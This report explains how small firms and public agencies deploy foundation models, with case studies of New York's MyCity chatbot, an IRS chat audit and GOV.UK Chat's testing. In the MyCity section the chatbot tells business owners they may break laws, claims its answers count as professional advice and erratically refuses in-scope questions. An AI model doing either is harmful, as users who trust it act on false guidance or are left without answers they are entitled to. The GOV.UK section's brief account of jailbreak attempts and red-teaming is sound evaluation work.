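# Responsible deployment of foundation models by small firms and public agencies

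## Who builds, adapts and deploys a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Foundation models that produce text are called large language models, or LLMs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, as do many products with other names. Few organisations can afford to train their own model, so most use one that another company has trained. Engine's *AI Essentials*, a primer from an American advocacy group for startups, notes that the computing alone often costs millions of dollars, and that a startup's own model would probably be out of date by the time it was trained.

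Responsible deployment means making sure a foundation model behaves acceptably in a particular service. This includes choosing the model, testing it, limiting what it may do, monitoring it after launch and putting things right when it fails. Large companies can hire people for this work, but a small firm or city office often cannot, even though it is still accountable to its customers or citizens for the model's output. How much of the work it can do depends first on which parts of the system it can see and change.

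### From the model provider to the deployer

A hypothetical ten-person firm installs and repairs heat pumps. Its website has an assistant that answers customers' questions about prices, warranties and appointments. Nobody at the firm writes software, and the assistant depends on three other companies.

The model provider trained the model. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The provider chose the training data and, after this initial training, trained the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

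A cloud service runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Some model providers sell this access directly instead of through a cloud service.

The finished product comes from a vendor, which has trained nothing itself. The vendor wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every customer's question, such as an order never to promise a refund. It also built a search. When a customer asks about a warranty, the software looks through the firm's documents, picks the passages that match best and hands them to the model along with the question. This design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to reduce hallucinations, the false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Finally the vendor added guardrails, checks outside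 the model that block or flag unsuitable questions or answers. (The EU's AI Act also uses "provider" for whoever puts an AI system on the market, which in this example would be the vendor.)

The heat-pump firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own service. It uploaded its price list and warranty terms, chose a few settings and pasted a line of code into its website. The table shows who typically has access to what, though contracts vary, especially over the logs.

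| | Model provider | Cloud service | Vendor | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses and sees it | No access | No access | No access |
| Weights | Sets and changes them | Stores and runs them | No access | No access |
| System prompt | Does not write it | Processes it with each request | Writes and changes it | Changes some settings, rarely sees the full text |
| Documents for the search | No part in choosing them | Processes the passages that the search finds | Stores them and builds the search | Chooses, uploads and corrects them |
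| Guardrails | Trains refusals into the model, may add filters | Offers filters | Sets those filters and adds its own | Switches some topics on or off |
| Usage logs | Access depends on the contract | Records requests, may keep the text for a time | Sees the conversations | Sees what the vendor's dashboard shows |

If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the warranty covers a part, the cause may be an out-of-date warranty sheet, which the firm can check in a minute. The search may instead have retrieved the sheet for a different pump, an instruction to sound helpful may have biased the answer towards yes, or a new version of the model may have replaced the old one overnight. The firm needs the vendor's help to investigate any of these three causes, and the vendor may have to ask the model provider about the last.

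Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, treat it as normal in such chains that each participant can generally see and control only what it manages directly. They add that the parts interact, so the system can fail without any single part malfunctioning. In their hypothetical example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combined text a mental-health crisis, a model drafts a crisis response, and a formal report is filed.

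### Four ways of using a model

The firm's assistant is a bought product, which is only one of the common arrangements. In the simplest, an employee uses a general chat tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot, with no separate vendor involved. The company behind the tool writes the system prompt and decides when to switch models. The employer can set rules about what staff may paste in and what they must check, and with a business subscription an administrator may be able to see some of the logs. If staff use personal accounts, the employer sees none of the logs and may not know that they use the tool.

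An organisation that buys an AI product gets a tool already adapted to a task, a supplier it can question, and a contract it can, in principle, negotiate. Software companies also add AI features to programs that an organisation already pays for, so it may start using AI without anyone deciding to adopt it.

An organisation with a programmer or two can instead build its own application through an API. It then takes on most of the tasks the table lists for the vendor. It writes the system prompt, builds the search, sets the guardrails and keeps the logs, and it can rerun its tests whenever something changes. It has no access to the model's weights, and the model provider still decides when to retire a version.

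An organisation that wants access to the weights needs an open-weight model, whose provider publishes them for download. Engine gives Meta's LLaMA as an example. The organisation can host the model on its own machines, so that customers' questions stay there and the model changes only when the organisation changes it. It can also fine-tune the model, which means altering the weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a few hundred past exchanges with customers. Some providers of closed models also sell fine-tuning through their API, but the customer only supplies the examples and never sees the weights. Hosting and fine-tuning an open-weight model take hardware and skilled staff, and fine-tuning can weaken the provider's safety training. The weights do not come with a list of the training data, and Neumann and Singh point out that the software wrapped around an open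 model can remain opaque to anyone who did not build it.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Evaluation means measuring how well a model or product does a defined task against a stated standard. A common tool is a test set, a fixed collection of questions with agreed standards for a good answer, which the tester reruns whenever the system changes. The heat-pump firm's test set might hold a hundred real customer questions, with the right answers taken from the firm's own paperwork. Monitoring begins after launch, when somebody reads samples of the logs, collects error reports and looks for changes in behaviour. It can catch failures that the test questions did not cover, though usually after a customer has encountered them.

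Model providers publish test scores, but these are a poor guide to how well a product built on the model will work. Consider a firm's product that searches for a relevant passage and gives it to the model to answer from. If the search finds the right passage for 90 of 100 questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly, the product gets about 86 right (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855), assuming it fails whenever the search does. A better model with 99% accuracy would raise that only to 89. Improving the search to find the right passage for 99 questions would raise it to 94 with the old model. Testing the model alone would miss the search failures, which are the larger problem in this example.

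Neumann and Singh argue that auditors mostly test either the bare model or the finished application from outside, and so miss how the components combine. An outside test shows that an answer is wrong, but not which component caused the error. This is a fair criticism of auditors, who may be able to demand access. The ten-person firm cannot inspect the components, but it can run an outside test, which needs only a list of questions and a person who knows the right answers. The firm knows its own warranty terms better than any model provider does.

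### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau measures AI use by businesses unusually often for an official count. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses and asks whether each used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". From 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

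Large firms use AI much more than small ones, but below about 50 employees size makes little difference. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys for each size of firm and found rates of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249. All the groups under 50 employees averaged between 21% and 24%, with firms of one to four people (23.3%) slightly above firms of five to nine (21.1%).

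These numbers are not comparable with older ones. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services", a wording that was not meant to capture simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). About 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. The Bureau changed the form again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" in place of AI. Willison's figures predate that wording. A share of firms also gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, but 32% when it weighted firms by employment.

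Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025. The rate two years earlier was 8.1%, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The survey covers enterprises with at least ten people, so the heat-pump firm would only just qualify. It counts any enterprise that uses at least one AI technology, which includes much besides foundation models. Text mining, the analysis of written content, was the most common use at about 12%, while 9% generated text, speech or code. The gap between small and large firms looks wider than in America. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 23% of German enterprises with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 57% of those with 250 or more. Across the countries for which the OECD (2026) has data, 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones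 used AI in 2025.

Britain's figure is higher. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%.

Other surveys go higher still, mostly for reasons of definition or sample:

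- EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. The 42% includes "algorithmic management", software that helps managers with matters such as schedules and staffing and that need not contain AI.
- An OECD survey found that 61% of small and medium-sized firms used at least one AI application. It reached them through online platforms, which favours firms already at home with digital tools, as Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters* notes.
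- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and arrived at 69% of firms.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. It counts payments, so it misses free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody opens.

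The safest estimate of AI use among small firms is the official range of roughly 17% to 24%, though the European and OECD figures date from 2025 and use has probably risen since. None of these business surveys cover government bodies. Evidence of their AI use comes from other records, such as the inventories that some agencies publish and the contracts they sign.

### What interviews, purchasing records and incident reports can show

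A firm's yes on a survey does not show how it tests the model or who reads the logs. Interviews come closest to revealing these practices. People can explain why they skipped a test or which workaround they rely on, which no document records. But they also forget things, present their employer in a good light, and cannot describe failures they never noticed. The samples are also small and unrepresentative. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. About 80% of the studies included Americans, nine included anyone in Asia, and two ran controlled experiments. The review excluded studies that dealt solely with public-sector developers, so applying its findings to a city office requires caution.

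Purchasing records do not depend on memory. They can show what an agency asked for, what the vendor promised and what the agency paid. Omissions can also be informative, such as a contract that does not mention testing. The records miss free tools and features added to existing software, and a promise in a contract is not evidence that the product works. Incident reports start with a harm that occurred, and a good one traces the failure through the chain to the step that allowed it. They cover only failures that someone noticed and chose to disclose, so dramatic and embarrassing failures are overrepresented. Because nobody counts the uneventful uses as well, a small firm cannot use these reports to work out how often such a failure happens.

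## New York City's chatbot for business owners

New York City ran its MyCity chatbot for a little over two years. Records of the case include reporters' tests, a council hearing, an audit and the city's written reply to the auditors. Mayor Eric Adams announced the bot on 16 October 2023 alongside a plan for the city's own use of AI, according to Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023). His successor, Zohran Mamdani, had it taken down by 4 February 2026.

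The city meant the bot to spare business owners a long search through its website by answering their typed questions in ordinary sentences. In the launch press release, which Balitang New York (2023) reposted, the city promised "actionable and trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". It advertised the bot as a source on complying with regulations and avoiding fines, which invited legal questions.

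The city's Office of Technology and Innovation operated the bot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. The software company Nuvalence worked on it with the Department of Small Business Services, whose web pages supplied the content. The city described answers drawn from official pages, often with a link, which is consistent with retrieval-augmented generation.

### What reporters asked

The first tests to attract wide attention appeared in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, which The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, published with THE CITY and Documented on 29 March 2024. The reporters asked the chatbot questions that a shopkeeper, employer or landlord might ask. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tested it with some housing questions and found more errors. The table gives some of the results.

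| Question | The bot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though an employer can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 that protects customers without bank accounts |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
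| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there any limit on rents? | No | Yes, for the many rent-stabilised apartments |

Quartz pointed out that the city's own website dates the ban on discrimination by source of income, which covers housing vouchers, to 2008. The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff each asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not. A tester who asked only once could have received the correct answer and missed the problem.

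The errors continued after the story came out. The Associated Press tested the bot on 3 April, and *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that it wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The bot also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told its customers.

Nobody knows how many owners acted on such answers, but the director of a restaurant trade group told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies.

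### How the tips answer went wrong

The chatbot's answer on tips shows how a system can find an official page on the right subject and still draw a false conclusion from it. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) quotes the answer. The chatbot begins with a yes, then gives two facts from the city's page on payroll and tip reporting: employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and the employer must report them in turn. It continues with "Therefore", concludes that the employer may take a portion of the tips, and refers the reader to the page.

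Both facts concern how tips are reported, not who may keep them. Section 196-d of New York's Labor Law forbids employers to demand or accept any part of an employee's tips. The linked page does not address who may keep tips, and a chatbot relying on that page alone should have said so.

A search of this kind typically ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so a passage about employers, employees and tips can rank high for a question about an employer's share of tips even if it doesn't contain the answer. Here the model received a passage that lacked the rule and drew a bad inference from it. The city could have checked in a few minutes whether the 2,000 pages included a better one or covered this piece of state law poorly.

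Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with city staff to ensure the answers were accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". The tips answer was grounded in one sense, since it cited a real city page. A guardrail that confirmed only that the page existed, or that the two facts appeared on it, would not have caught the error. A person or program has to check whether the passage supports the conclusion.

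The wrong answer on cash seems to have had a different cause. The bot answered that no regulation required businesses to accept cash, and it also answered that there were no rules on rents or on notice of changes to work schedules. The search probably found no relevant rule, and the model then answered that none existed. Instructing the model to answer "I could not find a rule on this" in such cases might have prevented some of these errors, though models do not always follow such instructions.

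### The city's defence

The technology office told The Markup that the bot was a pilot, would improve, and had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". Adams argued that finding problems in public use is how technology develops. An adviser compared the bot to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service.

Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington said people give government a different level of trust, which makes wrong advice from it more serious. Black wanted the bot taken down if the city could not run it responsibly. The restaurant trade group commended the city for trying but wanted the errors fixed at once.

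Adams had a point about public use, since people phrase questions in ways no tester would think of. But anyone could have predicted a question about whether an employer may keep tips, and the city employs people who know the answer. The chatbot may well have given thousands of accurate answers, but that number means little without the number of wrong ones.

The city also called the chatbot a pilot, but it exercised less caution than that term implies. A pilot usually limits who can use a service, lasts for a set time and has a standard for success. The British government tested its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in stages before launch, an approach that limits early errors to people who know they are testing. New York opened its bot to everyone and featured it on the home page of its business website. Two years later, officials told the city's auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta,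 or test, status.

### What the disclaimers could do

At the time of the first tests, a small note on the page warned that the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", but the same page described it as trained to provide official business information. The city changed the wording within days of the story, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The new wording called the bot a beta product and advised visitors to double-check its answers using the links and not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice.

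A reporter then asked the bot whether its answers could serve as professional business advice, and it replied that they could. A notice on a web page does not reach the model unless someone also adds it to the system prompt or the documents the bot searches, and apparently no one had done so here.

A disclaimer works when the reader can recognise a mistake or easily check the answer. An employment lawyer would have spotted the error about tips at once, but a café owner who did not know the rule could not have told from the answer that it was false. If she had followed the advice to use the link, she would have found a page on tip reporting that neither confirmed nor contradicted the answer. Other answers came with no link. To be safe, she would have had to research the law herself, although the city had offered the chatbot to save her that work.

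Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly told the city council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (2024) that having to fact-check the bot defeats its purpose. The warning was still worth having, because it was true and may have made some users more careful, but it could not make the bot suitable for yes-or-no questions about the law. For those, the city could have shown the sentence that states the rule, or passed the question to staff when it had no such sentence.

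The city has since proposed stronger rules for private companies. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that a draft rule of October 2026 would require businesses that use automated customer service to disclose it and let customers talk to a person instead. Their systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers.

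### How accurate the bot became

Besides adding warnings, the city corrected some of the bot's answers and appeared to limit the questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Later visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before using it. In March 2025, though, the city widened the bot's subject matter by adding content from 311, the general information service.

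The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined the chatbot in *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) and found that it now often refused questions it should have answered. When asked about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, it replied that its knowledge covered only New York City government topics, even though rubbish collection is one of them. It gave a detailed answer when asked the same question again. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could change the outcome, as could changing the word order in a question about summer camps. A refusal is safer for the user than an incorrect yes, but these refusals followed no pattern that a user could learn.

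The technology office maintained that the bot was more than 95% accurate, had almost no hallucinations and drew negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors disputed the arithmetic because the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded in its question-and-response log instead of the larger number of questions people asked. Dividing by the number of questions lowered the accuracy for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%. Users were asking about 1,100 questions a month, so roughly 80 to 170 a month did not get an answer that the office counted as accurate.

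The feedback figures are weaker evidence. In July and August 2025 users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, which is the share of rated answers. As a share of all questions, 50 is about 2.3%, close to the office's figure. Annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer, which would inflate the auditors' percentage, while the office's percentage treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it.

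A test set with dated results would have settled much of this dispute. The office told the auditors that it already red-teamed the bot, meaning that it tested the bot by trying to provoke failures. It supplied a one-page summary of testing in 2023 as evidence. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers, or how often the office had tested.

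### Cost and contracts

Mamdani announced the end of the bot early in 2026 while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, which he conceded would not close the gap. A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested that cutting the bot could save money.

Press reports give a higher figure than the mayor's. The Markup reported that building the bot's foundations cost nearly $600,000. Entrepreneur, citing ABC, put that cost at $600,000, and Futurism gave "upward of $600,000". These look like one figure for the initial build, rounded differently. The mayor may have rounded it down or meant the cost of running the bot.

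The chatbot's full cost was probably higher than the reported build cost, which does not appear to include maintenance or licences. At a council hearing in September 2024, the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, said that his own staff maintained the bot and that the city was also paying for the vendor's licences, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). The Comptroller's audit counts more than $100 million in spending on the whole MyCity programme, through more than 120 agreements, but gives no separate total for the chatbot.

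Brennan told the council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record. She also noted that a city disclosure had described the bot's training data as "proprietary to the vendor". That secrecy matters for public accountability, but the training data would probably not have explained the bot's answer about tips. The system prompt, the passages the search retrieved and the test results would have been more useful, and a city can ask for access to them when it signs a contract.

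The city has also been slow to develop wider controls on AI. In August 2026 the state comptroller found that New York had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how its government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

### A tax chatbot without a language model

Some of these problems do not depend on generative AI. In June 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a federal watchdog, published *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, an audit of the chat services that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers to people with unpaid taxes or late returns. IRS officials told the auditors that the automated chatbot uses no generative AI. It matches questions to set topics and returns replies that staff wrote in advance.

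In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the bot's menus and found 29 replies (14%) that needed improvement, including some with broken links. They also typed in 53 keywords, and 44 of them (83%) got an inadequate reply or none. Some keywords returned computer code. The auditors chose the keywords, so 83% doesn't measure how often the bot fails ordinary taxpayers. These failures are easier to notice than New York's, because a person who gets a broken link knows they still don't have an answer. Staff can also check every prewritten reply before launch, which is impossible when a model writes each answer on request.

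Even so, the IRS had neglected monitoring. Its bot asked users whether the information had helped, then thanked them with a message that the agency was collecting their feedback to improve the service. But officials told the auditors that nobody collected or reviewed the responses.

The IRS called its live chat, in which employees answer taxpayers' questions, a "pilot" from November 2017 to June 2025. Managers checked employees' chats monthly but said these checks did not count towards performance appraisals because the service was a pilot, although no agency-wide policy prevented managers from counting them. The IRS then made live chat permanent without having assessed whether it worked.

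## GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about British government services, such as tax, benefits and driving licences. It draws its answers from GOV.UK, the central website for government guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built the assistant in-house using a model it accesses through a cloud service. GDS spent more than two and a half years on trials before opening the assistant to everyone, whereas New York opened its chatbot to everyone at the start.

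### From prototype to launch

The first prototype, from July 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GDS tested it in five phases of a couple of weeks each and reviewed the results of every phase before starting the next, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Only government staff took part in the first three phases, and some of them tried to break the system. A dozen outside users tried it in the fourth, and GDS then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot.

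Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the assistant useful, but when GDS asked experts to grade a sample of its answers, they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. The assistant sometimes hallucinated, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

Two public pilots followed, one on the web from 2024 and one in the GOV.UK app in October 2025. By the second, GDS had replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude, as *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (PublicTechnology, 2026) also describes. On 26 March 2026 GDS turned the assistant on for all users of the app without announcing it, then monitored its use for seven weeks until the official launch on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions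 in that time, and that performance matched the last pilot's. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at the launch, so only about 1.4% of them had tried the assistant. The unannounced start limited how many people would encounter any error that the pilots had missed.

In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026), GDS still called the assistant experimental. Users have to opt in, and the assistant works only in the app, though GDS had planned to start testing a website version later in the year. GDS is also experimenting with letting the assistant carry out simple transactions for users, but the published pilots tested only its answers.

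### The path of one question

One of the government's example questions for GOV.UK Chat is "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?" A full answer has to combine pages from the tax authority and the benefits and education departments. GDS describes the steps in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in a transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Before anyone asks a question, GDS removes the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that do not suit a chatbot. In October 2025 about 100,000 pages remained. Software splits these along their headings into roughly 700,000 passages and keeps the headings with each passage. Without the headings, the model might receive a paragraph on who can apply without any indication of which benefit it concerns. An Amazon model called Titan then turns each passage into a list of numbers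 that represents its meaning.

The system checks the question for personal data. If it finds an email address, phone number or card number, it rejects the question and tells the user why. The check matches patterns of characters, such as an @ sign in the middle of text, so it would probably miss the baby's name. The first layer of guardrails also blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer.

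A language model then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer. Each kind has its own response, and the assistant can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. The new parent's question is broad, but GOV.UK has guidance that answers it, so the system searches for that guidance.

The search compares the meaning of the question with the meaning of each passage, so a passage about maternity pay can match a question that mentions only a baby. It then reorders the results using weights that favour current guidance over older or less relevant material. GDS staff set these weights after reviewing every type of document on the site. The weights are less effective against passages that cover the right subject but lack the answer, which was the failure behind New York's advice on tips.

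Claude receives the question, the chosen passages, and a system prompt with instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and cite the pages it uses. The October 2025 pilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which GDS did not fine-tune. When the passages cover only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points the user to the closest guidance.

In the second layer of guardrails, a language model checks the draft for tone, language, quality and any advice the assistant should not give. The user sees the answer only if it passes. This check makes it hard to start showing the answer while the model is still writing it. Users liked that option in tests, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails to offer it.

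The system keeps the question, the answer and the model's intermediate outputs for 12 months, so if the new parent gets a wrong answer, GDS staff do not need a vendor's help to look for the step that caused it.

### Six criteria and three kinds of checking

GDS judges each version by six criteria. A change should improve at least one of them without making any of the others worse. The failures in the table are hypothetical.

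| Criterion | What GDS wants | A failure on the new parent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages that the search found | The model adds a benefit that it remembers from its training |
| Relevance and answer rate | The assistant addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It refuses, or explains how to adopt a child |
| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK confirms every fact | It gives the wrong deadline for registering the birth |
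| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | It names a benefit but leaves out who qualifies |
| Reliability | Answers and performance stay consistent | It mentions Child Benefit on one try and omits it on the next |
| Reputational safety | The assistant avoids inappropriate content | It gives an opinion on the government's childcare policy |

An assistant could score well on accuracy by giving very short answers or refusing difficult questions, so GDS also needs to measure completeness and the answer rate. GDS checks facts against GOV.UK rather than the law itself, so an answer that repeats an outdated rule from a department's page can be marked accurate. In *GOV.UK has entered the Chat* (2025), GDS told departments that the assistant can only be as good as the content they publish.

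GDS uses automated tests to measure each change. Some test sets pair questions with ideal answers, and others pair them with the correct route. An LLM judge scores the new answers on several measures, including factual precision and factual recall. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the ideal answer's facts that the answer contains. If the ideal answer has five facts and the assistant gives four, three of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

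Content designers and subject experts from several departments also read conversations and grade the answers. GDS has run red-teaming exercises with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. This work is slower than automated testing, but a person can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a test for, such as an answer that is true but easy to misread.

GDS also uses software to monitor live conversations and flag possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. The software can miss a confident, well-written error, which is one reason GDS staff also read the logs.

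### What the pilots found

In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, as GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, analysed 576 survey responses, watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each, and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. In the app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, meaning those that GOV.UK guidance should cover.

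Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. GDS credits both its data scientists and improvements in the models, and the figures do not separate the two. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures answered part of a question correctly. That makes the 10% failure rate less alarming, but a missing condition can still lead someone to apply for the wrong benefit, and GDS gave no breakdown of how serious the failures were.

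In the web pilot the assistant sometimes gave no answer because it could not interpret the user's wording with confidence. After GDS let it ask clarifying questions, it answered 88% of in-scope questions. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would therefore answer 880. If 90% of those answers are accurate, the result is:

- 792 accurate answers
- 88 answers that are not fully accurate
- 120 questions without an answer

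If both figures describe the same sample, the 90% must apply to the 880 answers, because 880 answers cannot include 900 accurate ones. So about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The 88 flawed answers are more concerning than the 120 missing ones because users may not notice the flaws. At the same rates, the 15,000 questions asked during the quiet launch would have produced up to about 1,300 answers that were not fully accurate.

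GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. GDS put accuracy ahead of speed and found that users accepted the wait, though they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers.

In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses GDS lists for the app pilot. The 2023 prototype had scored almost the same, with nearly 70% and just under 65%. A survey this small could easily miss a modest improvement, but the similar scores are still a reason not to use satisfaction as a stand-in for accuracy, which had improved considerably since GDS's earliest measurement.

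### How much the samples can prove

GDS did not specify which sample gave the 90% accuracy score. If it was the 1,338 questions from the app pilot, the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 91.5%. This range reflects the uncertainty of testing on a sample, since other questions would have given a slightly different score. The method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples.

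A small office that tests 50 questions and gets 45 accurate answers also has a score of 90%, but its interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%, so the office cannot tell whether its assistant fails on one question in five or one in 25. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many questions.

Fifty questions are much more useful for finding faults. If a fault affects 5% of questions, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it affects 1%, the chance falls to 39%. An office can raise its chances by choosing questions likely to expose faults, such as those about rules that have just changed, but the score then no longer estimates how well the assistant answers ordinary questions.

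Across the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the assistant, meaning to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. These made up nearly 2% of all questions, and all the attempts failed. By the usual 95% standard, this rules out a long-run success rate above about 0.6%, or one in 170, but not a lower one. If 0.6% of attempts succeeded, the chance of seeing 508 failures in a row would be 0.994⁵⁰⁸, or about 5%. When no attempts succeed, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

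This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, that future attackers will resemble the pilot's users, and that GDS noticed every success. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Twenty variations on one trick from the same user reveal less than twenty different tricks would, and a skilled attacker who finds a method that works can share it. A jailbreak that got past the guardrails might also have gone uncounted. According to the transparency record, testing by the AI Security Institute and a separate security check showed that the system was resilient overall, but neither could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

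### The Open Data Institute's test

GDS produced all of these scores itself, and its test sets were not public in October 2025. Researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation in London, and their collaborators have built a public test on the same subject. They did not test GOV.UK Chat, but their results give an idea of how well models answer such questions without its search.

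For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, in a style based on real requests for advice on Reddit and other forums. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models that they could not test as widely. All 11 models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

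Software split each answer into individual claims, and another language model checked every claim against the reference answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The earlier example, with 75% precision and 60% recall, would score 0.67.

Without example answers to imitate, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. The medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so most answers were good and a minority lowered the averages. The Open Data Institute lists some of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

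No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of questions, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Its lower answer rate is partly an advantage if it would have got many of those questions wrong, but GDS has no figure for how many.

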